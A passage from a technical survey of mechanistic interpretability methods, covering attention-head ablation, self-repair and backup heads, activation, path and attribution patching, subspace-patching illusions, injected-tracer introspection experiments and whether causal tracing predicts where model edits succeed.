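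Removing L0H14 did not lower the score on the ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions that are also multiple choice. The usual evaluation software has models answer MMLU with a letter and ARC with the text of the answer, so the head may be specific to choosing letters. Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B and suggest that smaller models rely more on mechanisms shared by all questions in the same format.

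### Cost, recall and model size

Compressed sensing saves fewer evaluations than the GSM8K comparison suggests. In that comparison, it used 100 evaluations to find heads that lowered the score by 48.4 points when switched off, while greedy search used 5,120 to find heads that lowered it by 55.4. However, the 48.4 is from a better-than-average search, and the 100 evaluations don't include tuning. Bair and colleagues tried different numbers of runs and different fractions of ablated heads, then kept the setting whose heads lowered the score most. Their recommended starting grid has nine settings, which take 1,800 evaluations in total. Testing every head once takes 1,024 evaluations and found heads that lowered the score by 47.9 points.

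The method also returns different heads on different attempts. Bair and colleagues compared its results with a ranking obtained by testing every head once. With 100 evaluations, recall (the fraction of the top heads in that ranking that the method also found) was 0.33 for the top five heads and 0.5 for the top two. With 300, it rose to 0.53 and 0.67. They say recall was low because only two heads matter much and the rest are close to interchangeable. That explains the poor recall on the top five, but not why the method missed half of the top two. A head that was switched off in only two runs, each time with about 19 others, is easy to misjudge.

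Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly. The table gives the average loss from ablating five heads for mathematics (GSM8K) and five for code (MBPP, a set of short programming tasks). The shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | GSM8K, intact (%) | Points lost | Share lost (%) | MBPP, intact (%) | Points lost | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
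| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62 | 46.2 | 10.4 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 100 |

Of the three Qwen models, the largest loses the fewest points on mathematics. In the Llama models, the loss in points grows from 1B to 3B and then levels off, but a model that starts at 32.9% has fewer points to lose. As a share of the original score, the loss shrinks as the Llama models get larger. The share lost rises with size only for the Qwen models on code, and only slightly. Another weakness of the comparison is that Qwen2.5-14B scores below Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K before any ablation, which probably reflects a problem with the form of its answers more than its mathematics.

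### When removing heads helps

Ablation can also raise a score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves performance on a task. They ablated every head separately on one set of examples, kept the ten best, tried all 175 combinations of one to three of them, and tested the best combination on held-out examples.

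The score improved in all 12 combinations of model and task. SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, gained the most, rising from 70.4% to 83.5% on Arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on the same task. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.4 points, or 14 problems out of 1,000, which could be chance.

Nguyen and colleagues offer one explanation, using a model with three attention heads trained on two tasks that require different weights on the same input. The correct output is 0 times the input for task A and a number $a$ times the input for task B. If the model gives the input a weight $w$, the squared error is $w^2$ on A and $(a - w)^2$ on B, and the average is lowest at $w = a/2$. With $a = 2$, the trained model uses a weight of 1 and has an error of 1 on each task. The paper proves that training concentrates the weight on this input in particular heads. Removing those heads sets the weight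 to 0, which lowers the error on A to 0 and raises it on B to 4. So a head can harm one task even after training has minimized the average error. They don't claim that this happened in SmolLM3.

An ablation measures a head's net contribution, including any interference. A head with an effect near zero may do nothing, or it may help with some problems and cause errors on as many others. Counting the problems that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right would distinguish these cases. The intact model's score can also understate its skill. SmolLM3 could evidently do more arithmetic than it showed, unless the three heads affected only how it wrote its answers.

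### Self-repair

A head can matter a lot in the intact model and still have a small effect when ablated, because later components make up for its loss. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, write the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures performance as the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John", where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference is 2.57 in the intact model, and zeroing all three name movers changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads take over.

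McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model recalling facts, and named it after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though it should be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

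When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of what was lost. The model had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing this kind of compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

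#### Measuring it for single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

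Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the score rose above its original level. Because the repair is incomplete on average, Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to still find the most important heads. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline components, or components used in narrow tasks where the repair may be nearly complete.

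Some of the effect has nothing to do with other components taking over. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final activation by a number $S$ proportional to the activation's length. Removing a head usually makes the activation shorter, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no heads or MLPs after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

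Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Switching off the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation disturbs the scale most, so they recommend avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed.

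#### Counterweights

Other cases of self-repair depend on how the intact model already works. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the formula records a self-repair of 0.7. No other component has replaced the head's contribution. The head's net effect in the intact model was already 0.3, and ablation measures that correctly.

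Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for self-repair in general. In each of four models, they identified one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false judgement, then varied the dose to those neurons and measured what later components contributed. For a later component $r$, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

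A component that switched on only after a loss would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons' signal, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses reasonably well.

The evidence is narrower than the claim because Ahmad and colleagues chose only components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and tested them on a single kind of task. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zero ablation can fall outside that range. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, so the mix of causes probably varies with the task and the type of component.

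Layers oppose one another even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. For random vectors with this many dimensions, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. Numbers were among the tokens with the most reversals. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first described backup heads, so reversal between neighbouring layers can't fully explain those heads.

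#### Backup heads

GPT-2's backup heads look more like replacements. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the three name movers together with their eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A backup that does nothing until the main heads are gone can't be distinguished from an irrelevant head by ablating heads one at a time. They therefore measure how much each head's effect grows once the main heads are off:

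$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without the main heads} - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with them}$$

Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Holding the recovered heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary", which shows that these heads compensate for the missing name movers.

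Ahmad and colleagues studied the same circuit and found that seven of the ten later heads they could test were counterweights whose response was linear in the dose. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a linear head can look dormant. A head with $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes 0 at a dose of 1, which is the intact model, and 2 at a dose of 0. It would look dormant until the researcher removed the signal, even though its response follows the same line at both doses.

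*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two kinds of response in Pythia-410M by removing, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As the removals continue, the backup heads contribute more, while other heads that had been suppressing copied words gradually stop doing so. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remains. The backup heads do not respond when the study cuts only their direct input from the retrieval heads, so the signal that triggers their response must reach them indirectly.

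The compressed-sensing search assumes that the effects of switching off different heads add up, and self-repair undermines that assumption too. If two heads can each do the same job, the search detects them only in runs where both are off. When each head is off in two of 100 runs, a given pair is off together in an average of 0.04 runs. The search will therefore find heads that have no backup but miss most of those that do.

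Greedy search has a better chance of finding backup heads, because it looks for each new head with the earlier ones already off. In Llama-3.1-8B, L18H18 is third on the greedy list for both GSM8K and Arithmetic, after L16H21 and L15H13, but it isn't in the top five for either dataset when Bair and colleagues ablate each head separately. Yan found that zeroing all attention from layer 18 onwards in Llama-3-8B didn't affect addition. Both results would make sense if L18H18 were a backup for L16H21 and L15H13, the two heads that fetch the numbers. To confirm this, a researcher would have to ablate L18H18 with those two heads on and again with them off.

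## Swapping and injecting activations to follow a computation

Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, so the damage doesn't show whether the head was carrying a number, recognising the plus sign or doing something that every prompt requires. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the head's activation with its activation on a second prompt that differs in a single respect, such as one of the numbers. Any change in the output must then come from that difference.

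*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of source prompt affects what patching finds, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying in activations from the same sentence in Italian finds the parts of the model that track the language, while copying them from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark.

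### The procedure

To find the heads that carry the second number in an addition, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a clean prompt, "132 + 129 =", and a corrupted one, "132 + 147 =". The answers are 261 and 279.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved clean value and let the later layers respond.
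5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer, and repeat for the other heads.

The usual measure is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ is the logit of 261 minus the logit of 279. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. The numbers below are invented.

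| Run | Logit of 261 | Logit of 279 | Difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 18 | −6 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both heads score 0.5, but only patching head A raises the logit of the right answer. Patching head B lowers the logit of the wrong answer, 279, which almost any damage could do because the corrupted run starts out strongly favouring it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

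They still trust the logit difference more than other measures. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy doesn't change unless a patch changes the top answer. Yan's copying experiments on Llama-3-8B used such an all-or-nothing measure, which works for finding when the whole answer has arrived but would miss a head that supplies part of it.

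Recovery can also fall below 0 or above 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patch may push the model in the opposite direction or overshoot the clean behaviour. If the two prompts produce nearly the same output, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) excluded cases where the gap was 0.05 or less, a rule set before the data were collected.

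As with Han and colleagues' minimal pairs, a component with the same activation on both prompts scores 0, however important it is. Finding a head that recognises the plus sign would require a different corrupted prompt, such as "132 − 129 =".

### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. It tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) to test whether the behaviour depends on the component.

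Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a circuit that needs both with one that needs either.

| | Both are required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in a corrupted run | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour restored |
| Corrupt A in a clean run | Behaviour breaks | No effect, because B still works |

A researcher who only corrupts components one at a time would miss two components if either is enough to produce the behavior. Restoring components one at a time would reveal that pair, but would miss two components that are both required. GPT-2's backup heads resemble the first case, but they usually make up for only part of what is lost when the main heads are corrupted.

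In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that attend to the first and second number are probably both required to restore the original answer. If the corrupted prompt were "215 + 347 =", restoring only the head for the first number would at best produce the sum 132 + 347, which answers neither prompt.

Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", since the saved value already reflects what the head copied. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring it back if "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

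Patching results hold only for the chosen prompts and can change with the measure and the size of the component, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in presenting patching as a way to make definitive causal claims. The evidence is stronger when restoring a component brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and both effects appear on new examples.

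### From causal tracing to current practice

The method became widely known through causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts, though other researchers had swapped activations between inputs by 2020. Causal tracing is a form of denoising that needs only one prompt. The researcher corrupts it by adding random noise to the vectors for its tokens, then restores clean activations one at a time and looks for those that bring the fact back. (Whether that is also the place to edit the fact is a separate question.)

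Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers now seldom use the noise. If it is only slightly weaker than in the original study, the model may still answer correctly, leaving nothing to restore. Using a second prompt instead also gives researchers more control, because they know exactly what has changed.

Recent studies use patching to test ideas about what an activation contains. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests the hypothesis that activations record which word fills which role in a text. It patches in substitutes built from the words and their roles instead of copying clean activations. In the openly published model OLMo-2-13B, the substitutes restored behaviour almost exactly as well as the copied activations, at every layer and at all 14 token positions tested. This supports the hypothesis better than ordinary patching could, because copying an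 activation also copies everything else it contains.

Patching studies also need fair controls. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examines how a general instruction at the start of a prompt changes a model's computation. It replaces activations in the five layers that the instruction changes most with those from a run without the instruction, then does the same for the five layers that the instruction changes least. A model passes if the first swap alters the output more. But swapping activations that are similar in both runs would have little effect even if the model relied heavily on those layers. Replacing activations in both sets of layers with ones from an unrelated prompt would be a fairer comparison.

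An intervention location that works in one model may not work in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of transferring a task between prompts. One copies a layer's activation from a prompt with five worked examples into a prompt without any. The other adds the average outputs of the attention heads that patching ranks highest for the task. Success varied widely across up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, even after a search for the best layer.

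### Following a signal from one component to another

Ordinary patching of head A changes the input of every later component, so it doesn't show how A's effect reached the output. A might write to the output directly while head B adjusts the strength of the signal, or A might affect the output only through B.

Path patching changes what component A sends to one chosen component, B, without changing what A sends to the others. Each component's input is a sum, so the researcher can replace A's term in B's input and leave that term alone in the other components' inputs. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the early head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back "Prize".

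Testing paths one by one takes a lot of compute because there are so many. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention heads alone form about 508,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reduces the work by searching backward from the output. The search finds the components whose connections to the output matter, then the components whose connections to those matter, and so on back to the input. It never examines the inputs of a component it has rejected, so wrongly rejecting one early can make it miss a whole branch of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching large units first, such as the residual stream at one layer, and testing paths last.

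### Estimating patches from gradients

Even ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a component with activation $a$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. One run on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradient for every component.

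The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head gives a token 0.1% of its attention, and the clean activation would raise that token's score by 10. The token's share of attention would actually rise to about 96%. But near 0.1% the share hardly changes with the score, so the gradient predicts a rise to only about 1%.

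*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared this estimate with one that takes the gradient halfway between the two activations. The halfway version was closer to the true effect at most locations in the network, but it requires setting each location to its own halfway value, which loses much of the original estimate's speed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction.

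*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the usual compromise of screening components with gradients and confirming the best candidates with exact patches. The patches reveal which candidates' effects were overestimated, but the researcher will miss components whose effects were underestimated, such as the head above, unless they also run exact patches on a sample of the rejected components.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

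If a component carries several properties at once, a researcher may want to patch only one direction $v$ within it. With $v$ scaled to length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search is a common way to find the direction $v$. It trains $v$ so that the patch changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction found this way can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

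Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the network's three hidden numbers are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, since it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1. Patching the third number changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third number, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1$, also 5. The difference in the disconnected first number has made the dormant second number nonzero. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the first two numbers carry the input.

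Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The model must track whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name movers. The researchers trained one direction in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between prompts with the names in opposite order.

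The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
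| The disconnected part alone | 0 | 13.9 |

The third row is the test Makelov and colleagues propose. The MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on the output. The researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions and patched along the rest. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared, even though the removed part has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, where they counted a part as disconnected if the name movers couldn't read it, most of the effect remained.

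The first row supports the same conclusion. Swapping all the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, so this swap gave no evidence that the MLP was passing on the position of the names. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so patching along a learned direction can succeed even when the MLP's weights are untrained.

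### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a genuine location. They applied it to the third number in the copying network, whose direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the signal appears to fail the test.

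This result comes from the scaling. The remaining vector has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula needs a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the discrepancy larger, but putting the rescaled vector into the formula gives an output of exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with one output has only one direction that feeds it. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, and there the test gave different results for the two learned directions.

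Their more general objection is sound. Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction that faithfully represents a property may have a disconnected part. Finding such a part is evidence of an illusion only if removing it also removes most of the effect.

Wu and colleagues would instead judge a direction by how often the patched model gives the intended answer on pairs of prompts not used in training. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, not as an illusion. They also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. That criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentences for testing.

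However, counting changed answers can miss components that matter. When Wu and colleagues trained directions on single attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including the two that earlier work had found important. Yet when they trained a direction on all the heads together, leaving out either of those two lowered the score the most. Likewise, a low score for the MLP direction doesn't prove that the MLP contributes nothing.

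Neither side thinks the layer 8 MLP normally carries the position of the names, but they disagree about what to call a direction there that still has the intended effect when patched. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. For locating a capability, this distinction matters less than whether the model uses the pathway when nobody patches it.

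### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the learned direction scored 46.7% and patching the whole activation scored −8%, so the rest must have contributed roughly −55%. Training that rewards a larger effect will select such a direction.

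Tanyel and Ayvaz check each learned direction by comparing it with a patch of the whole activation at the same location, which needs no training. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a film review as positive or negative. Patching a learned direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the output 86% as far as changing the entire review would. Patching the whole activation there moved it at most 10% as far, even when they also patched one other part of the sentence. When they held attention fixed, 89% of the learned direction's effect disappeared, because the patch had worked mainly by drawing more attention to that word.

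In six models, patching the whole activation had no reliable positive effect at 4,630 locations. Patching only the learned direction did have a reliable positive effect at 4,300 of them, and this effect was significantly larger than the whole activation's. Training the direction to match the whole activation's effect removed most of the excess.

They recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects, and not treating a learned direction's effect as evidence that the model uses that direction when patching the whole activation has no effect. But the ratio can't show whether a direction is genuine. In the copying network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so its ratio is 1, and the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole activation. Patching the whole activation can also have no effect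 because two parts that the model uses cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely to be true of so many MLP layers.

### Injected tracers

A researcher can also add an artificial vector at one point in the computation, rather than swapping in an activation from another prompt, and look for traces of it further on. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study whether models can report on their own internal states.

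In one experiment, OLMo 3 32B was given nine numbered sentences, and the same vector was added to the residual stream at every word of one sentence. The vector was either a random direction or one associated with a concept such as volcanoes. The model was told that one or more sentences might have undergone an internal change and was asked which one had. On the same trials, a linear probe was used to predict the sentence from the activation at the last token. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

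The model's developers published checkpoints saved during training, so Rubin and colleagues could follow both measures over time. At layer 0, they added vectors four times as long as a typical activation, and they read the result at layer 24.

| Stage of training | Probe (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

Early in training, a probe could read the location of the change almost perfectly at the last token, but the model's answers were at chance. Even before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Moving the injection point to layer 6 lowered the released model's accuracy to 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%.

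In a second experiment, Rubin and colleagues removed the question and instructions and used three networks with random weights. They added random directions at layer 6 and read layer 24 at later tokens they had not altered. The probes had to work on sentences they hadn't seen in training.

| Length of the vector, relative to a typical activation | Accuracy just after the sentences (%) | Accuracy 256 tokens later (%) |
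|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing added) | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 21.5 |

Even in untrained networks, which have no learned skills, a signal injected into one sentence leaves a readable trace hundreds of tokens later. The signal must travel through attention, because blocking all attention from later tokens to the altered sentence removed the disturbance completely. A transformer's attention heads mix earlier tokens into later ones even when their weights are random, so a signal's arrival doesn't show that training built a pathway for it, let alone that the model uses it.

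The trace also depended on the layout of the text. Probes trained on numbered sentences scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new numbered text, but fell to chance when the researchers removed the numbering from the same text. Removing the numbering also shortened the prompt, which may have contributed to the drop.

The results from random networks depend on a strong injection, which limits what we can infer from them about ordinary signals. When the injected vector was only as long as a typical activation, the probes barely beat the control, so training may still explain why a probe can easily follow a natural signal through a trained model. To test this, Rubin and colleagues made the same injection in trained and random networks. Just after the sentences, a vector of length 4 gave 53.0% in the trained model, about twice the figure for random networks. After 256 tokens, the trained model scored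 only 14.8%, compared with 14.1% for its control, which had nothing added. They couldn't explain why that control was above chance, so they drew no conclusion about how training changes the spread of the signal.

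## Finding which weights hold a learned capability

Ablation and patching act on activations, but the weights responsible for an important activation may belong to a much earlier component. Suppose one neuron multiplies its input by a weight $a$, and a second multiplies the result by a weight $b$. Training changes $a$ from 0 to 2 and leaves $b$ at 1. Given the input 3, the original network outputs 0 and the trained network outputs 6. A researcher can copy one item at a time from the trained network into the original.

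| Item copied | Output |
|---|---|
| First neuron's activation | 6 |
| Second neuron's activation | 6 |
| First neuron's weight | 6 |
| Second neuron's weight | 0 |

Copying activations marks both neurons, although training changed only the first, because the second passes on what it receives. An attention head can similarly collect results from earlier layers. Copying weights finds the right neuron here, but it can miss changes that have an effect only in combination. If training had changed both weights from 0 to 1, copying either one alone would leave the output at 0.

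### Whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it

People who edit models have often assumed that the location of important activations shows which weights to change. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where their editing method, ROME, would rewrite a fact. ROME makes a small change to the matrix that one MLP uses to write to the residual stream. By default, it edits layer 6 of GPT-J, because causal tracing found the largest average effects in the early layers.

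Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP activations around a given layer. They then used ROME at nine different layers to replace the right answer with a false one, such as Sweden. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ is its probability afterwards, the edit's score is

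$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

A strong causal tracing effect at a layer did not predict that a fact would be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect well outside the layers that ROME and a related method edit, yet the edits still worked.

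In a regression on the rewrite scores, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation must therefore lie between the last layer and the others, which left little for causal tracing to predict.

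The other experiments are more convincing because their scores varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and four further goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, leaving 41.5% that causal tracing could have explained. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit imitated causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's tokens. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

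Their proposed explanation is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer may then override what several others add to the residual stream. They acknowledge that this would be surprising, because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

They also conclude that causal tracing and editing measure different things. Causal tracing finds where the activations carry a fact during a run, while editing finds where changing the weights will alter the answer. The success or failure of an edit therefore neither confirms nor refutes a tracing result. The experiments covered short factual prompts in two models, so they don't show whether the same is true of a skill such as addition.

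### Editing random heads

Hase and colleagues compared layers, but researchers often make narrower claims, such as that a few attention heads control a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested such a claim about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. It followed an earlier study that trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 16 with the most accurate probes.

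The earlier study edited these heads by adding a fixed vector to each one's output. The vector was the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers, multiplied by a chosen strength. The 2025 analysis repeated this edit on the selected heads and on 16 random sets of 16 heads, then scored how truthful and informative the model's answers were. Editing the selected heads produced much better scores than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often made no noticeable difference.

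This comparison favours the selected heads, because the same activations determine both the selection and the edit. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will do badly and its edit vector will be mostly noise. To remove this advantage, the analysis trained the edit directly on pairs of true and false answers:

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

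Here $r$ is the residual stream after the unedited layer, $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes, and $H$ is the set of heads that the edit may use. Training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_h$.

Trained edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as an edit that could use every head. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, so this result is not strong evidence that the capability is located in the selected heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were as effective as editing the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work.

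The single-head result is less extreme than it sounds because the edit can write through only one head, but $a \cdot o$ in the formula reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A head that carries no information about truthfulness could still apply an edit whose strength depends on the other heads' outputs. A full test of a single head would need an edit that reads only that head's output.

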